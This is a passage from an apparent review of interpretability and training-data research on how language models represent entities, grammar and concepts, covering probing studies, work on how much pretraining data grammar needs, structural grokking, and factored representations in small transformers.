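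With 38 of its 672 attention heads working normally, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. Random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. Gemma and Llama models both showed this kind of retrieval, but in Gemma the address was clear in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads, while in Llama it was mainly in the keys.

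A representation of the order in which entities are mentioned is useful as an abstraction only if it works for new content. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) derived vectors for order of mention from plain lists of four facts about people and food, and used them to make models select a chosen fact. On lists with new names and foods, the vectors worked in 80.5% of cases for Qwen, 52.2% for Gemma and 29.3% for Llama. In paragraphs with varied wording and unrelated sentences between the facts, the figures were 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%. Random directions never worked. The encoding of order is not tied to particular words or to one sentence pattern, but it is less reliable in prose, where most entities appear.

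Tang and colleagues found a similar mixture of reuse and duplication in CodeLlama. The model used mostly different heads to link objects to boxes in the opening description and in later "put" instructions, but both sets of heads passed on an object's position through much the same part of the hidden state. A study could therefore have found two mechanisms or one, depending on whether it compared only the heads or only the encoding of position.

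### Two characters in one hidden state

An address picks out one entity at a time, but some questions require two. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single hidden state can describe more than one character. They wrote 10,000 prompts, each with four-sentence descriptions of eight characters. Each description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They took the hidden states at the full stops from a middle layer of Qwen3-32B.

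Bogdan and Lindsey's probe could learn several encodings of each trait, which they call slots, and choose between them:

$$p_e=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{e,k}\,W_k^\top h\Big),\qquad \alpha_e=\text{softmax}(R_e^\top h)$$

Each $W_k$ is a linear probe for all 15 traits, applied to a hidden state $h$, and $R_e$ sets the weight of each of the $K$ probes when the target is character $e$. The combined probe had to predict the trait of every character described so far.

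With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time, with two 47.0% and with four 56.3%. It would score about 27% if a single slot identified only the current character's trait and the probe guessed the rest, and about 46% if two slots covered the current and previous characters. The one-slot and two-slot results are close to these figures, and the slots did specialise in this way. The first character in the list also remained easy to decode long after its description had ended.

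The weights of the "current-entity" and "prior-entity" slots had a correlation of only 0.11. Some difference between the slots is necessary, because an identical encoding of *brave* for both characters would not show which of them was brave. But a well-factored model could use one encoding of *brave* together with a marker for the character. The relations between traits would then be the same in both slots, so if *brave* were close to *honest* in one, it would also be in the other. The correlation between the two sets of relations was only 0.34. This looks more like two encodings of each trait than one encoding in two places, although the less accurate prior-entity probe probably has noisier weights, which would lower the correlation.

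Interventions showed that the model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes. Suppose the text says that Alice is tall and then that Bob is cool. Alice's name and trait can be decoded from this slot in Bob's tokens. When the model was asked who came after Alice, changing what Bob's tokens encoded about the previous character shifted it towards a different answer. Adding a previous character whose trait was the opposite of Bob's also made the model more likely to report a conflict between neighbouring characters.

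Changing Bob's tokens had virtually no effect on the model's answer when it was asked whether anyone was tall or had to name the tall character. Changing Alice's own tokens affected both answers. A probe would correctly decode Alice's height from Bob's tokens, and a researcher could easily assume that the model uses that information to answer questions about Alice.

### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

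Because of this limit, Bogdan and Lindsey considered an example that contains four facts but that people understand easily: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

| | Prepares | Consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | food | drinks |
| Bob | drinks | food |

In a GPT-like model, the hidden states of the first *Alice* and *prepares* contain nothing about *food*, because it comes later. The natural place to store both facts about food is the token *food* itself, or the full stop after it. If the model stored there only that Alice, Bob, preparing and consuming are all involved, it would store exactly the same things at *drinks*. To answer "What does Bob prepare?", it also has to store both pairings of person and verb in the same place.

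The models had to complete sentences such as "Bob is the one who prepares", with no room for reasoning. Guessing would score 50%. A model that stored one of the two facts at each object and guessed the other would score 75%, so even that score would not show that a model can store both facts.

Qwen3-32B was barely above chance, and much larger open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, regularly gave wrong answers. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store each fact at a different name. So the errors aren't caused by the vocabulary or the number of facts.

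The newest models in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded most consistently, so the failure is not a permanent limit of language models. Bogdan and Lindsey did not examine how these two succeed, and the models' behaviour alone cannot show which method they use. The models might combine each person and verb into a single vector, keep two separate slots, or avoid the problem by storing one fact at *food* and the other at the full stop. The first two methods would be real improvements in how a hidden state represents several entities, while the third would be a clever use of the available space.

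### When two people become "them"

A plural pronoun requires a model to treat several entities as one. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, gave Qwen3-1.7B openings such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where *them* is a natural continuation. A matched set replaced *sister* with *bike*, which makes *her* more natural. They copied the outputs of attention heads from the *bike* version into the *sister* version, looking for heads where this lowered the probability of *them*.

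They found three groups of attention heads. "Pronoun interpretation" heads in the middle layers connect each pronoun to its antecedent, such as *he* to *John*. "Plurality formation" heads then attend from the last word, *at*, to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". Finally, "pronoun selection" heads in layer 23 attend to the individual people and directly affect the choice of pronoun. Dang and colleagues found comparable heads in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT-2.

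The wording affected the grouping much as it does for people. The models favoured *them* less after "Mary with Emma" than after "Mary and Emma". In the "with" version, the main plurality head paid almost no attention to the second person. Unlike Clark and colleagues, Dang and colleagues also used interventions.

It is less clear that the model forms a plural entity. *Sister* names a person and *bike* does not, and the words *and* and *with* differ in grammar. Heads that detect these cues could raise the probability of *them* without representing Mary and her sister as a unit. A stronger test would check whether the model can attach a new fact to the pair and use it later. Dang and colleagues studied only two-part phrases like this one, and they acknowledge that the heads may not be specific to coreference.

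### Lasting records or answers on demand

This evidence suggests that the models researchers have examined internally mostly assemble answers about entities when needed. Facts stay near the words that introduced them, and the model retrieves them when they are needed to answer a question or interpret a pronoun. Sorodoc and colleagues' fading similarities, the missing record of the boxes and the late application of swaps all fit this account. Some information is carried forward, as the prior-entity slot shows, but the model uses it for only a narrow range of questions.

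This doesn't make the models disorganised. A transformer can attend to any earlier word in its input, so it has less need to keep a summary of each entity than a system that reads a text once and must rely on memory. It finds different entities by the same means, such as order of mention, and these are abstract enough to work with new names and objects. Its weakness is in combining facts. A removal tag that isn't tied to a box is a shortcut that fails when two boxes contain a pill.

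The evidence that models work out answers on demand is strongest for short, artificial texts and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The results for Alice and Bob suggest that current frontier models may organise entities differently. Models that reason step by step can also write "Box 1 now contains the peach and the watch" before they answer, which gives them an up-to-date record in the text rather than in their internal representations.

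## Training data and the learning of abstract rules

To find out whether well-organised concepts depend on very large data, researchers have to alter the training and see how the model changes. Sinha and colleagues did this by shuffling RoBERTa's training text. Other experiments vary the amount of text, its variety, the length of training or the prediction task. These factors are easy to confuse, because a larger collection of text is usually more varied and takes longer to train on.

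### Carrying a grammar over to new words

An and colleagues built their test of abstraction from COGS, a 2020 test of compositional generalisation, the ability to handle familiar words and constructions in new combinations. The model has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the simplified version they used, "Emma liked that a girl saw" becomes LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL), where CCOMP links the two clauses.

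In task B, the training sentences have at most two levels of nested clauses, while one set of test sentences has up to 12. A second set attaches phrases such as "on a tray" to subjects, although in training they attach only to objects. Earlier work had shown that these training sentences are not enough for a neural network to learn the whole grammar.

Task A has the same grammar as task B but different words. The sentence "Soke incurve huave the soon upon" becomes the formula INCURVE (SOKE) LG UPON (SOON), with *huave* in the role of *that* and LG in the role of CCOMP. Memorising which words occur together in task A is useless for task B, but learning the rules should help. A contrast task kept the sentences of task A but reversed the order of the formulas, so it taught the same words with different rules.

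An and colleagues used GPT-2 and T5, a Google transformer that reads one text and writes another. The table shows how often each model got a whole formula right on task B.

| Model | Task B only | Task A, then B | Contrast task, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pre-trained | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2, pre-trained | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5, from scratch | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

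Task A helped the pre-trained models a lot, but the contrast task did not help. Extra practice at writing formulas therefore cannot explain the improvement, and the models must have learned something about the grammar that did not depend on the words. The effect was smaller with real languages. Training T5 on German-to-French translation before English-to-Romanian raised its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.0 to 35.1. With the French word order reversed, the score was only 26.2.

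What T5 learned from task A also seems to be concentrated in a small part of the network. An and colleagues identified the 36 of its 432 attention heads that mattered most for the new sentences. Freezing those heads while T5 trained on task B raised accuracy from 92.8% to 96.6%, presumably because the training would otherwise have overwritten some of what they stored. Freezing 36 random heads made no difference.

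The models trained from scratch scored above 98% on new examples of task A, but hardly any of this performance carried over to task B. An and colleagues conclude that general pre-training is critical for abstraction. Their results support this for transfer to new words, but the comparison puts networks without pre-training at a disadvantage, because many of the words in task B are new to them and have embeddings that start out random. In a pre-trained network, similar words already have similar embeddings, so a rule that works for one noun has a good chance of working for another. Pre-training may have supplied the word classes that the rules depend on, rather than a general ability to abstract.

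Pre-trained models needed surprisingly few examples of the grammar. On the test of nested clauses, going from about 300 examples of task A to 3,400 raised T5's accuracy by about 50 points, while going from 3,400 to 680,000 raised it only from 82.8% to 89.2%. Model size mattered more than the number of examples. With 3,400 examples, small T5 scored 31.9% and large T5 scored 96.7%. Even with 680,000 examples, small T5 reached only 39.4%.

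### From one million words to 30 billion

An and colleagues compared full pre-training with none, which leaves open how much is enough. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) tested some of the amounts in between. They compared RoBERTa models pre-trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. For comparison, people learn their first language from roughly 10 to 100 million words.

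They used edge probes, description length, BLiMP and five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding.

| What the test measured | When most of the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Syntax, with edge probes | 90% of it by about 10 million words |
| All edge-probing tasks together | 90% of it by 20 million words |
| Agreement in BLiMP | Between 1 and 10 million words |
| Questions and other long-distance links in BLiMP | 90% of it between 1 and 100 million words |
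| Pronouns that require common sense, with edge probes | Between 1 and 30 billion words |
| SuperGLUE | Fastest above 1 billion words on most tasks, and mostly still rising at 30 billion |

The probe percentages are relative to the best model tested, usually RoBERTa-base, so they show when a smaller model had nearly caught up with it, but not that either model had mastered syntax. A probe score can also level off because the probe itself has reached its limit. The BLiMP results avoid this problem and support the same conclusion. With 100 million words, RoBERTa was within 9 points of human accuracy, and further data improved it by only 6 points. It never became very good at contrasts involving quantifiers, such as "more than two" and "at least two".

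A standard transformer can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models need so much more text to do well on SuperGLUE. The tasks may need common-sense knowledge, which is hard to get from a small amount of text. Or a model may encode a grammatical property long before it can use it well.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, had tested the second possibility on the same models. They fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes, using training examples consistent with either of two rules. In a simplified version of one task, the first class contains sentences like "The men were claiming that a vase broke", and the second contains sentences like "Some men claimed that a vase was breaking". A model could learn the grammatical rule that sentences in the first class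 have a main verb ending in "-ing", or the surface rule that they contain *the*. The two rules classify the test sentences differently. "Some men were claiming that a vase broke" belongs to the first class by the grammatical rule and to the second by the surface rule.

The score runs from −1, for a model that always follows the surface rule, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical rule. If the classes are the same size and errors are spread evenly between them, a model that follows the grammatical rule in a fraction $a$ of the sentences scores $2a-1$. For example, a model that follows it in 90% of the sentences scores 0.8.

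There were 20 such tasks, combining four grammatical properties with five surface ones. On control tasks where only one rule worked, nearly all the models could learn nearly all the properties, though models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words handled two of the grammatical properties poorly. But when both rules worked, every model pre-trained on up to 1 billion words mostly chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base often chose the grammatical rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

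The choice also depended on the surface property. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, but they had a strong bias towards capitalisation.

Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training examples with ones that fitted only the grammatical rule. The model pre-trained on 1 billion words began to favour the grammatical rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training set. Models pre-trained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the model pre-trained on 1 million words never fully switched to it. In one of the tasks, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 such examples out of 10,000.

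This is the best support for the claim that orderly use of concepts requires very large amounts of training data. The claim should still be stated carefully, because models trained on little data already represented the grammatical properties and lacked only a preference for them. A few dozen well-chosen examples could partly make up for billions of missing words.

The jump between 1 and 30 billion words may not be due only to the amount of text. RoBERTa-base was trained for longer than the smaller models, and on news and web pages as well as the Wikipedia articles and self-published books they used. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of T5, in which training on about 500 million words, repeated to make 34 billion tokens, gave similar results on language tasks to training on 34 billion tokens of fresh text. They take this to suggest that the number of training steps might matter more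 than the amount of distinct text, within reasonable limits.

### When concepts form during pre-training

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined 19 saved versions of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, from the first training step to the last. These versions can show changes during training that a comparison of finished models would miss. They wanted to know when next-word prediction puts pressure on how a model represents a concept, and when a probe can decode that concept.

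Training reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to a hidden state shows which small changes to that state would affect the prediction most. A probe supplies the directions $U$ that encode a concept, and the share of the gradient that lies along them is

$$\pi=\frac{\sum\|U^\top g\|^2}{\sum\|g\|^2}$$

summed over many positions in a text. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers and the concept takes up $k$ directions, a random choice of directions would capture a share of $k/d$ on average. The researchers therefore calculate $\log_2\big(\pi/(k/d)\big)$, then subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on arbitrary labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. They call the result Concept Energy.

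If a concept has 10 directions out of 1,000, chance would give it 1% of the gradient. If it gets 8%, the first quantity is 3. If the probe with arbitrary labels gets 2%, its quantity is 1. The Concept Energy is then 2, which means the real concept captures four times as much of the gradient as the arbitrary one.

For 12 properties, including parts of speech, dependency labels and types of named entity, Concept Energy was close to zero in the first 32 steps and then mostly positive. Its first peak came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. This order depends heavily on which point is used to date Concept Energy. The point at which half the total had accumulated came before the steepest rise for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

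A more robust finding is that learning a concept isn't always a single event. In about 45% of cases, a layer's Concept Energy for a property peaked more than once, sometimes long after the probe's score had levelled off. The way prediction depends on the directions that encode a concept can therefore keep changing while the probing curve is flat.

Wang and colleagues also compared these training steps with changes in behaviour. In the smaller Pythia model, a probe's ability to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural rose most steeply around step 297, Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, and agreement accuracy on BLiMP rose most steeply around step 1,414. Pythia reads about 2 million tokens per step, so the steepest rise in agreement accuracy came more than 2 billion tokens after the probe's. This resembles the delay that Warstadt and colleagues found between a model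 representing a property and preferring it, although the tests are very different.

The study covers only two models from one family and warns that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but the interventions that reversed BERT's verb predictions made large ones.

### Training far beyond a perfect score

The strongest evidence against a need for very large data comes from small transformers that Murty and colleagues trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. Linguists have long used this task to study whether children learn rules about phrases or about word order. A phrase rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, while a word-order rule moves the first auxiliary. Both rules give the right question for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", as they do for all the training questions.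 They give different results only for sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary wrongly gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?".

Earlier studies had reported accuracy below 20% on such sentences and concluded that transformers prefer the word-order rule. With much longer training, most of Murty and colleagues' models eventually switched to the rule about phrases. The researchers called this "structural grokking", after "grokking", a network's sometimes sudden improvement on new cases long after it has fitted its training data. On a second task, changing verbs from past to present, average accuracy rose from below 50% to nearly 80%.

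The number of layers also mattered, with models of intermediate depth usually succeeding and very shallow or very deep ones mostly failing. To find out why, Murty and colleagues measured how closely each model's internal computation could be approximated by one that builds up a sentence phrase by phrase. The approximation was closest for the models with the best depth. But the trees that best described the computation became more like correct parse trees in all the models, including those that kept getting the questions wrong. A network can evidently have roughly the right tree without relying on it enough to generalise.

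Murty and colleagues' 100,000 examples, at about 20 tokens each, total some 2 million tokens, a tiny fraction of RoBERTa-base's training data. A vanilla transformer therefore doesn't need very large data to learn a rule about phrases. However, the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, and half the examples were copying exercises that included the kind of sentence used in the test. The model was therefore trained on such sentences and only had to learn how to turn them into questions. Murty and colleagues did not vary the amount of data, so the minimum needed can't be determined from their experiment.

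An and colleagues saw a similar delay in a pre-trained model. T5 reached 90% of its final performance on task A about 48,000 steps before what it had learned became equally useful for task B. Someone who looked only at the task A score would have stopped training much too early.

The two studies seem to disagree about networks trained from scratch, but Murty and colleagues tested familiar words in new structures, whereas An and colleagues changed the words. The models' training also differed, and the most important difference may be what they had to predict.

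### Predicting the whole sentence

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the studies with negative results had trained models to predict only the answer, while Murty and colleagues had trained them to predict every token. For the walrus sentence, the whole example has 21 tokens: ten for the statement, one that asks for a question, and ten for the question. A language model minimises

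$$-\sum_{t=1}^{21}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The usual method for tasks like translation includes only the terms from 12 to 21.

Researchers compared five training objectives on five tasks, including forming German questions and turning active sentences into passive ones. Almost all the models were close to perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but only those trained to predict every token did well on new structures in all five tasks. These models averaged about 75% on English questions, with some runs reaching 100% and others scoring much lower.

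The best-controlled comparison used the same kind of network for both objectives and changed only which tokens it was trained to predict. On English questions, networks trained to predict the whole sequence scored 76% on average, while those trained to predict only the answer never scored above 60% at any of the many sizes tried. On German questions and passives, answer-only networks of some sizes matched those trained on the whole sequence, so the objective doesn't fully explain the difference. Recurrent neural networks, an older type, also learned the rule about phrases when they had to predict every token but not when they had to predict only the answer, so the advantage is not specific to transformers.

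Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a rule about phrases is unnecessarily complicated for choosing one auxiliary, but that the added complexity is justified when the model also has to predict the rest of the sentence. This may also help explain why T5 failed when trained from scratch, since T5 normally trains on the answer alone. An and colleagues also used a third as many training steps and a tenth of the learning rate. Nobody has yet rerun their test with these settings changed, so pre-training may still be necessary for transfer to new words.

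The training objective matters most when the data do not determine the rule. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) found that BERT-like transformers closely approximated the best possible method for artificial tree-structured data, whether they were trained to fill in masked symbols or to classify whole sequences.

### Two rules in one network

A model that gives the right answers may still contain the wrong rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a model partway through training, when it formed only 30% of the new questions correctly, and searched for sets of attention heads that would follow one rule consistently when the other heads were switched off. They found one set that followed the phrase rule on all the new sentences and another that followed the word-order rule on all of them. Both sets handled familiar sentences perfectly.

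The search first found heads for the word-order rule after about 6,000 training steps and heads for the phrase rule after about 9,000, when the whole model was still only 5% correct. Both sets of heads remained for most of the rest of training, even as the model's answers came to follow the phrase rule. The search used 100 of the new sentences to choose the heads for the phrase rule, so it might have created the rule by selecting heads rather than found a rule the model had already learned. This is less likely because the same search failed on networks with random weights.

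This shows that a model can behave well even when its internal organisation is disorderly. Adding training examples that distinguish between the rules may help. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only the phrase rule to the original 100,000, the model quickly learned to perform perfectly, and searches with 128 different settings found no heads that followed the word-order rule. Both rules had apparently persisted because the original data contained nothing that contradicted either one.

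### More kinds of sentence

Adding examples that rule out a shortcut is one way to make training data more varied. Ahuja and colleagues also tested variety while keeping the number of examples the same. They trained models on sets of 50,000 sentences in which the verb's form could be explained by agreement with either its subject or the nearest noun. One set used 12 patterns of word types, such as article, singular noun and verb, and the other used 120.

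The model showed no preference for either rule on new sentences when trained on 12 patterns, but clearly preferred agreement with the subject when trained on 120. The amount of data was the same in both cases, so something about the variety of patterns must have made the difference.

To explain why, they calculated which grammar best accounts for each set of patterns. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a grammar $G$ given data $D$ is

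$$p(G\mid D)\propto p(D\mid G)\,p(G)$$

The first factor is higher for grammars that fit the data closely, and the second is higher for shorter grammars. The table gives the logarithm of their product, so the number closest to zero is best.

| Grammar | 12 patterns | 120 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Builds sentences from phrases | −203 | −1,006 |
| Builds sentences from left to right | −220 | −1,235 |
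| Lets any word type follow any other | −172 | −2,355 |
| Lists every pattern separately | −311 | −5,141 |

With only 12 patterns, the calculation favours a grammar with almost no structure, because phrases would add complexity without enough benefit. With 120, a left-to-right grammar needs 63 rules, whereas one with phrases needs only 38 because it can reuse the same parts. The transformers' behaviour matched the calculation in both cases. However, two cases are limited evidence, and the larger set was not only more varied but also contained relative clauses, which may be especially informative about phrases.

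More variety in the training data does not always bring steady improvement. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) trained models from 50 random starting points on each of several data mixtures. Models settled into memorising the examples when variety was low and into a general rule when it was high, but training was unstable in between. Because such results can depend on luck, a study that trains only a few models could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

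New patterns help, and so do new words, up to a point. When An and colleagues kept task A at about 34,000 examples and increased the number of linking words like *huave* from 1 to 16, T5's accuracy on task B rose from 66.5% to 88.4%. At 128 words it was 84.2%, perhaps because each word appeared too rarely. With 680,000 examples and 128 words, accuracy rose to 93.5%.

The order of the data may matter too. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) describes a study in which models learned rules about phrases more readily if pre-training began with simpler language, such as speech addressed to children. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more variety is better. Short sentences may make phrases easier to discover, and a model may then need variety to learn that they matter.

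### Can built-in structure replace data?

If vanilla transformers need a lot of data because nothing in their design favours phrases, building in a preference for phrases should reduce the amount they need. In *Pushdown Layers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this by giving a transformer a running record of the sentence's structure. For each word, the record holds a number showing how deeply the word lies inside the phrases completed so far. After "The dog is", it reads 1, 1, 0, because *The* and *dog* form a phrase and *is* has not yet joined one. The next word, *happy*, combines with *is*, and the two phrases then combine into a sentence, so the record becomes 2, 2, 2, 2.

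Each depth has its own learned vector, which the model adds to a word's hidden state when it calculates attention:

$$\text{softmax}\big([h_j+d_{kj}]^\top W_{\text{key}}^\top W_{\text{query}}\,h_k\big)$$

Here $h_k$ is the hidden state at the current position, $h_j$ is that of an earlier word, and $d_{kj}$ is the vector for the earlier word's depth. The model can therefore learn to skip the contents of a finished phrase, but it doesn't have to.

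After training on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, the modified model did as well on a set of syntax tests as an ordinary transformer trained on over 40 million. The researchers estimated that, across the range they tested, the ordinary model needed three to five times as much data to match the modified one. In sentences such as "The author that hurt the senators is good", the modified model attended less to *senators* and chose the right verb almost 80% of the time, compared with less than 60% for the ordinary model.

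The modified model needs less raw text, but it also needs a parse tree for every training sentence. The trees came from an automatic parser trained on sentences that people had annotated. The ordinary transformer was trained without parse trees, so the comparison combines the effects of the new design and the extra information.

Another comparison in the same study helps to separate them. It involves an earlier method that leaves the transformer's design unchanged and adds the parse tree to the training text as extra tokens.

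| Model | BLiMP | Other syntax tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary transformer with trees in its text | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Pushdown Layers | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the trees, and the new design added little. The scores in the middle row come from earlier work, so small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that the standard design can learn to use grammatical structure fairly well when the training data make it explicit. Ordinary text leaves it implicit, and vanilla transformers may use much of their training data to infer it.

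## Small networks whose correct structure is known

Researchers have no agreed account of how a network should organise English, so they can't always tell whether an encoding such as BERT's for grammatical number is fractured. In a small artificial world, they can work out the ideal organisation beforehand and compare it with what a network learns.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues studied networks that each generate a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. Researchers can display any neuron in the same way, by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there. They can therefore see everything the network computes for every possible input, which is not feasible for a language model.

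The main picture was a slightly lopsided skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Visitors saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents. The site then made a new generation by randomly changing the weights in the networks that generated the parents, and occasionally adding neurons or connections. The site set no target, so people followed whatever looked interesting, often starting from an image that someone else had published.

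Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. They then took a second network with the same layers, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method, to reproduce the skull's 65,536 pixels. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original.

Because a skull is roughly symmetric, a well-organised network would encode the pattern once and use it for both sides. A neuron that computes a bell-shaped function of horizontal position makes this easy. It has the same value at 0.3 and −0.3, so anything computed from it alone is symmetric. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons showed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides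 matched only in the final output.

The networks also responded differently when Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions that almost always broke the symmetry. The results were similar for an apple from Picbreeder. One weight in the evolved network swung the stem around the top, while in the trained copy a weight that changed the apple's size also changed the stem.

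A network can encode a concept along a direction that combines many neurons, so single neurons may be the wrong place to look. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the trained network's layers along their main directions of variation, but the result looked only slightly tidier. When they varied the weights along random directions, the evolved network's skull again stayed symmetric, while the trained network's did not. A network with a more common type of neuron was also disordered. The trained network might still look orderly if described in some other way, and Kumar and colleagues judged order by eye. Still, the contrast is large and appears in all three pictures they examined, a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

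### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull picture to everything a language model knows, rather than to one of its answers, because the picture shows the network's output for every input it can receive. By this analogy, a language model could answer every question well and still be disordered inside. How likely this is depends on how closely training a language model resembles training a network to draw a skull.

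Unlike a language model, the skull network trained on every pixel and never had to handle a new input. Learning the symmetry would not have improved its fit, since two separately learned halves fit the picture as well as one half used twice. A language model constantly has to process new sentences, and reusing an encoding can help it predict them. Kumar and colleagues think a network that had to draw two skulls, or trillions, might eventually learn the symmetry or might only accumulate more special cases. They leave the experiment to others.

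The comparison also favoured the evolved network because the target picture was that network's own output, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. The picture came from a collection that people had bred for their own enjoyment, and people tend to like symmetry. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembled a skull, and later generations inherited it.

The evolved network also began small and grew, whereas the trained one had its full size from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effects of history, human choice and growth. In an earlier study cited by Kumar and colleagues, researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target causes some of the disorder, even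 without gradient descent. Language models also have a fixed training objective, though predicting all kinds of text is a much broader objective than drawing a skull.

None of these networks was a transformer. Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text and can copy information between positions, which may make reuse easier. Kumar and colleagues accept that these design differences could reduce or worsen fracture.

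Kumar and colleagues begin their evidence about language models themselves with GPT-3's uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three attempts out of three, but answered "10" every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that it had different procedures for adding different objects. That would explain the errors, but so would a single adding procedure that sometimes received a wrong number from whatever part of the model processes the sentence.

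Their better evidence comes from research on how transformers work internally. They describe a model trained on a very large set of Othello move sequences. It learned to keep track of the board, but apparently through many local rules, including one that applied only if a player had just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 were already occupied. The rules of Othello are simple and the same everywhere on the board, so this is a clear case of a transformer that learned a fractured version of a known structure despite plentiful data.

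### Five processes hidden in one stream of tokens

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Transformers learn factored representations*, using an artificial world made of five independent parts. Three of the parts were processes with three hidden states each. At each step, such a process emits one of three symbols and may change state. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state but can calculate the probability of each state, and the best possible prediction requires only these probabilities. The other two parts were processes that used the mathematics of a quantum bit and emitted one of four symbols at each step. Predicting them also takes three numbers, one of which is fixed.

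Shai and colleagues combined the five symbols at each step into a single token, which gave 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens. They trained small GPT-style transformers to predict the next token. The transformers received only arbitrary token numbers, with nothing to indicate that each stood for five symbols.

A network could solve this task in two ways. With a joint encoding, it would store a probability for every combination of the five hidden states. There are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and because their probabilities add up to one, the last follows from the others. With a factored encoding, it would store the probabilities for each process separately, which takes two numbers per process:

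$$3^5-1=242,\qquad 5\times(3-1)=10$$

If the processes are independent, the shorter encoding loses no information. When one process has a probability of 0.5 of being in its first state and another has a probability of 0.4, the probability that both are in their first states is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Multiplying in the same way gives all the other joint probabilities.

To find out which encoding the transformers used, Shai and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the last layer's hidden states. The number fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterwards. A joint encoding has 242 dimensions, but many of them vary very little, so it would have needed 135 directions by the same measure.

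The hidden states in the main experiment had only 120 numbers, too few for a joint encoding, so the important result comes from a larger transformer with 480 numbers per hidden state. It had ample room for a joint encoding but still learned a factored one.

Ten dimensions could hold the five processes jumbled together. To check for this, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions that the hidden states used. The five counts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all the data together. The two figures would be equal if the processes were perfectly separate, so they overlapped slightly.

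The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention. These had about 12 significant directions, as expected if the network had split each token into its original symbols. Telling three symbols apart takes two dimensions and telling four apart takes three, so the total is 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

The low number of dimensions is also some evidence against fracture. If the network had encoded each process twice, in different directions for different contexts, it would have needed about 20 dimensions.

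In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behaviour depended on the symbols from those before it. A factored encoding is still exact here, because anyone who has seen the symbols can update each process separately. The transformer again used 10 dimensions.

### When factoring costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made factoring inexact. A surprising symbol from one process is now a sign that the whole token may be noise, which makes the other four symbols less reliable too. Making the best predictions therefore requires tracking how the processes' probabilities are related.

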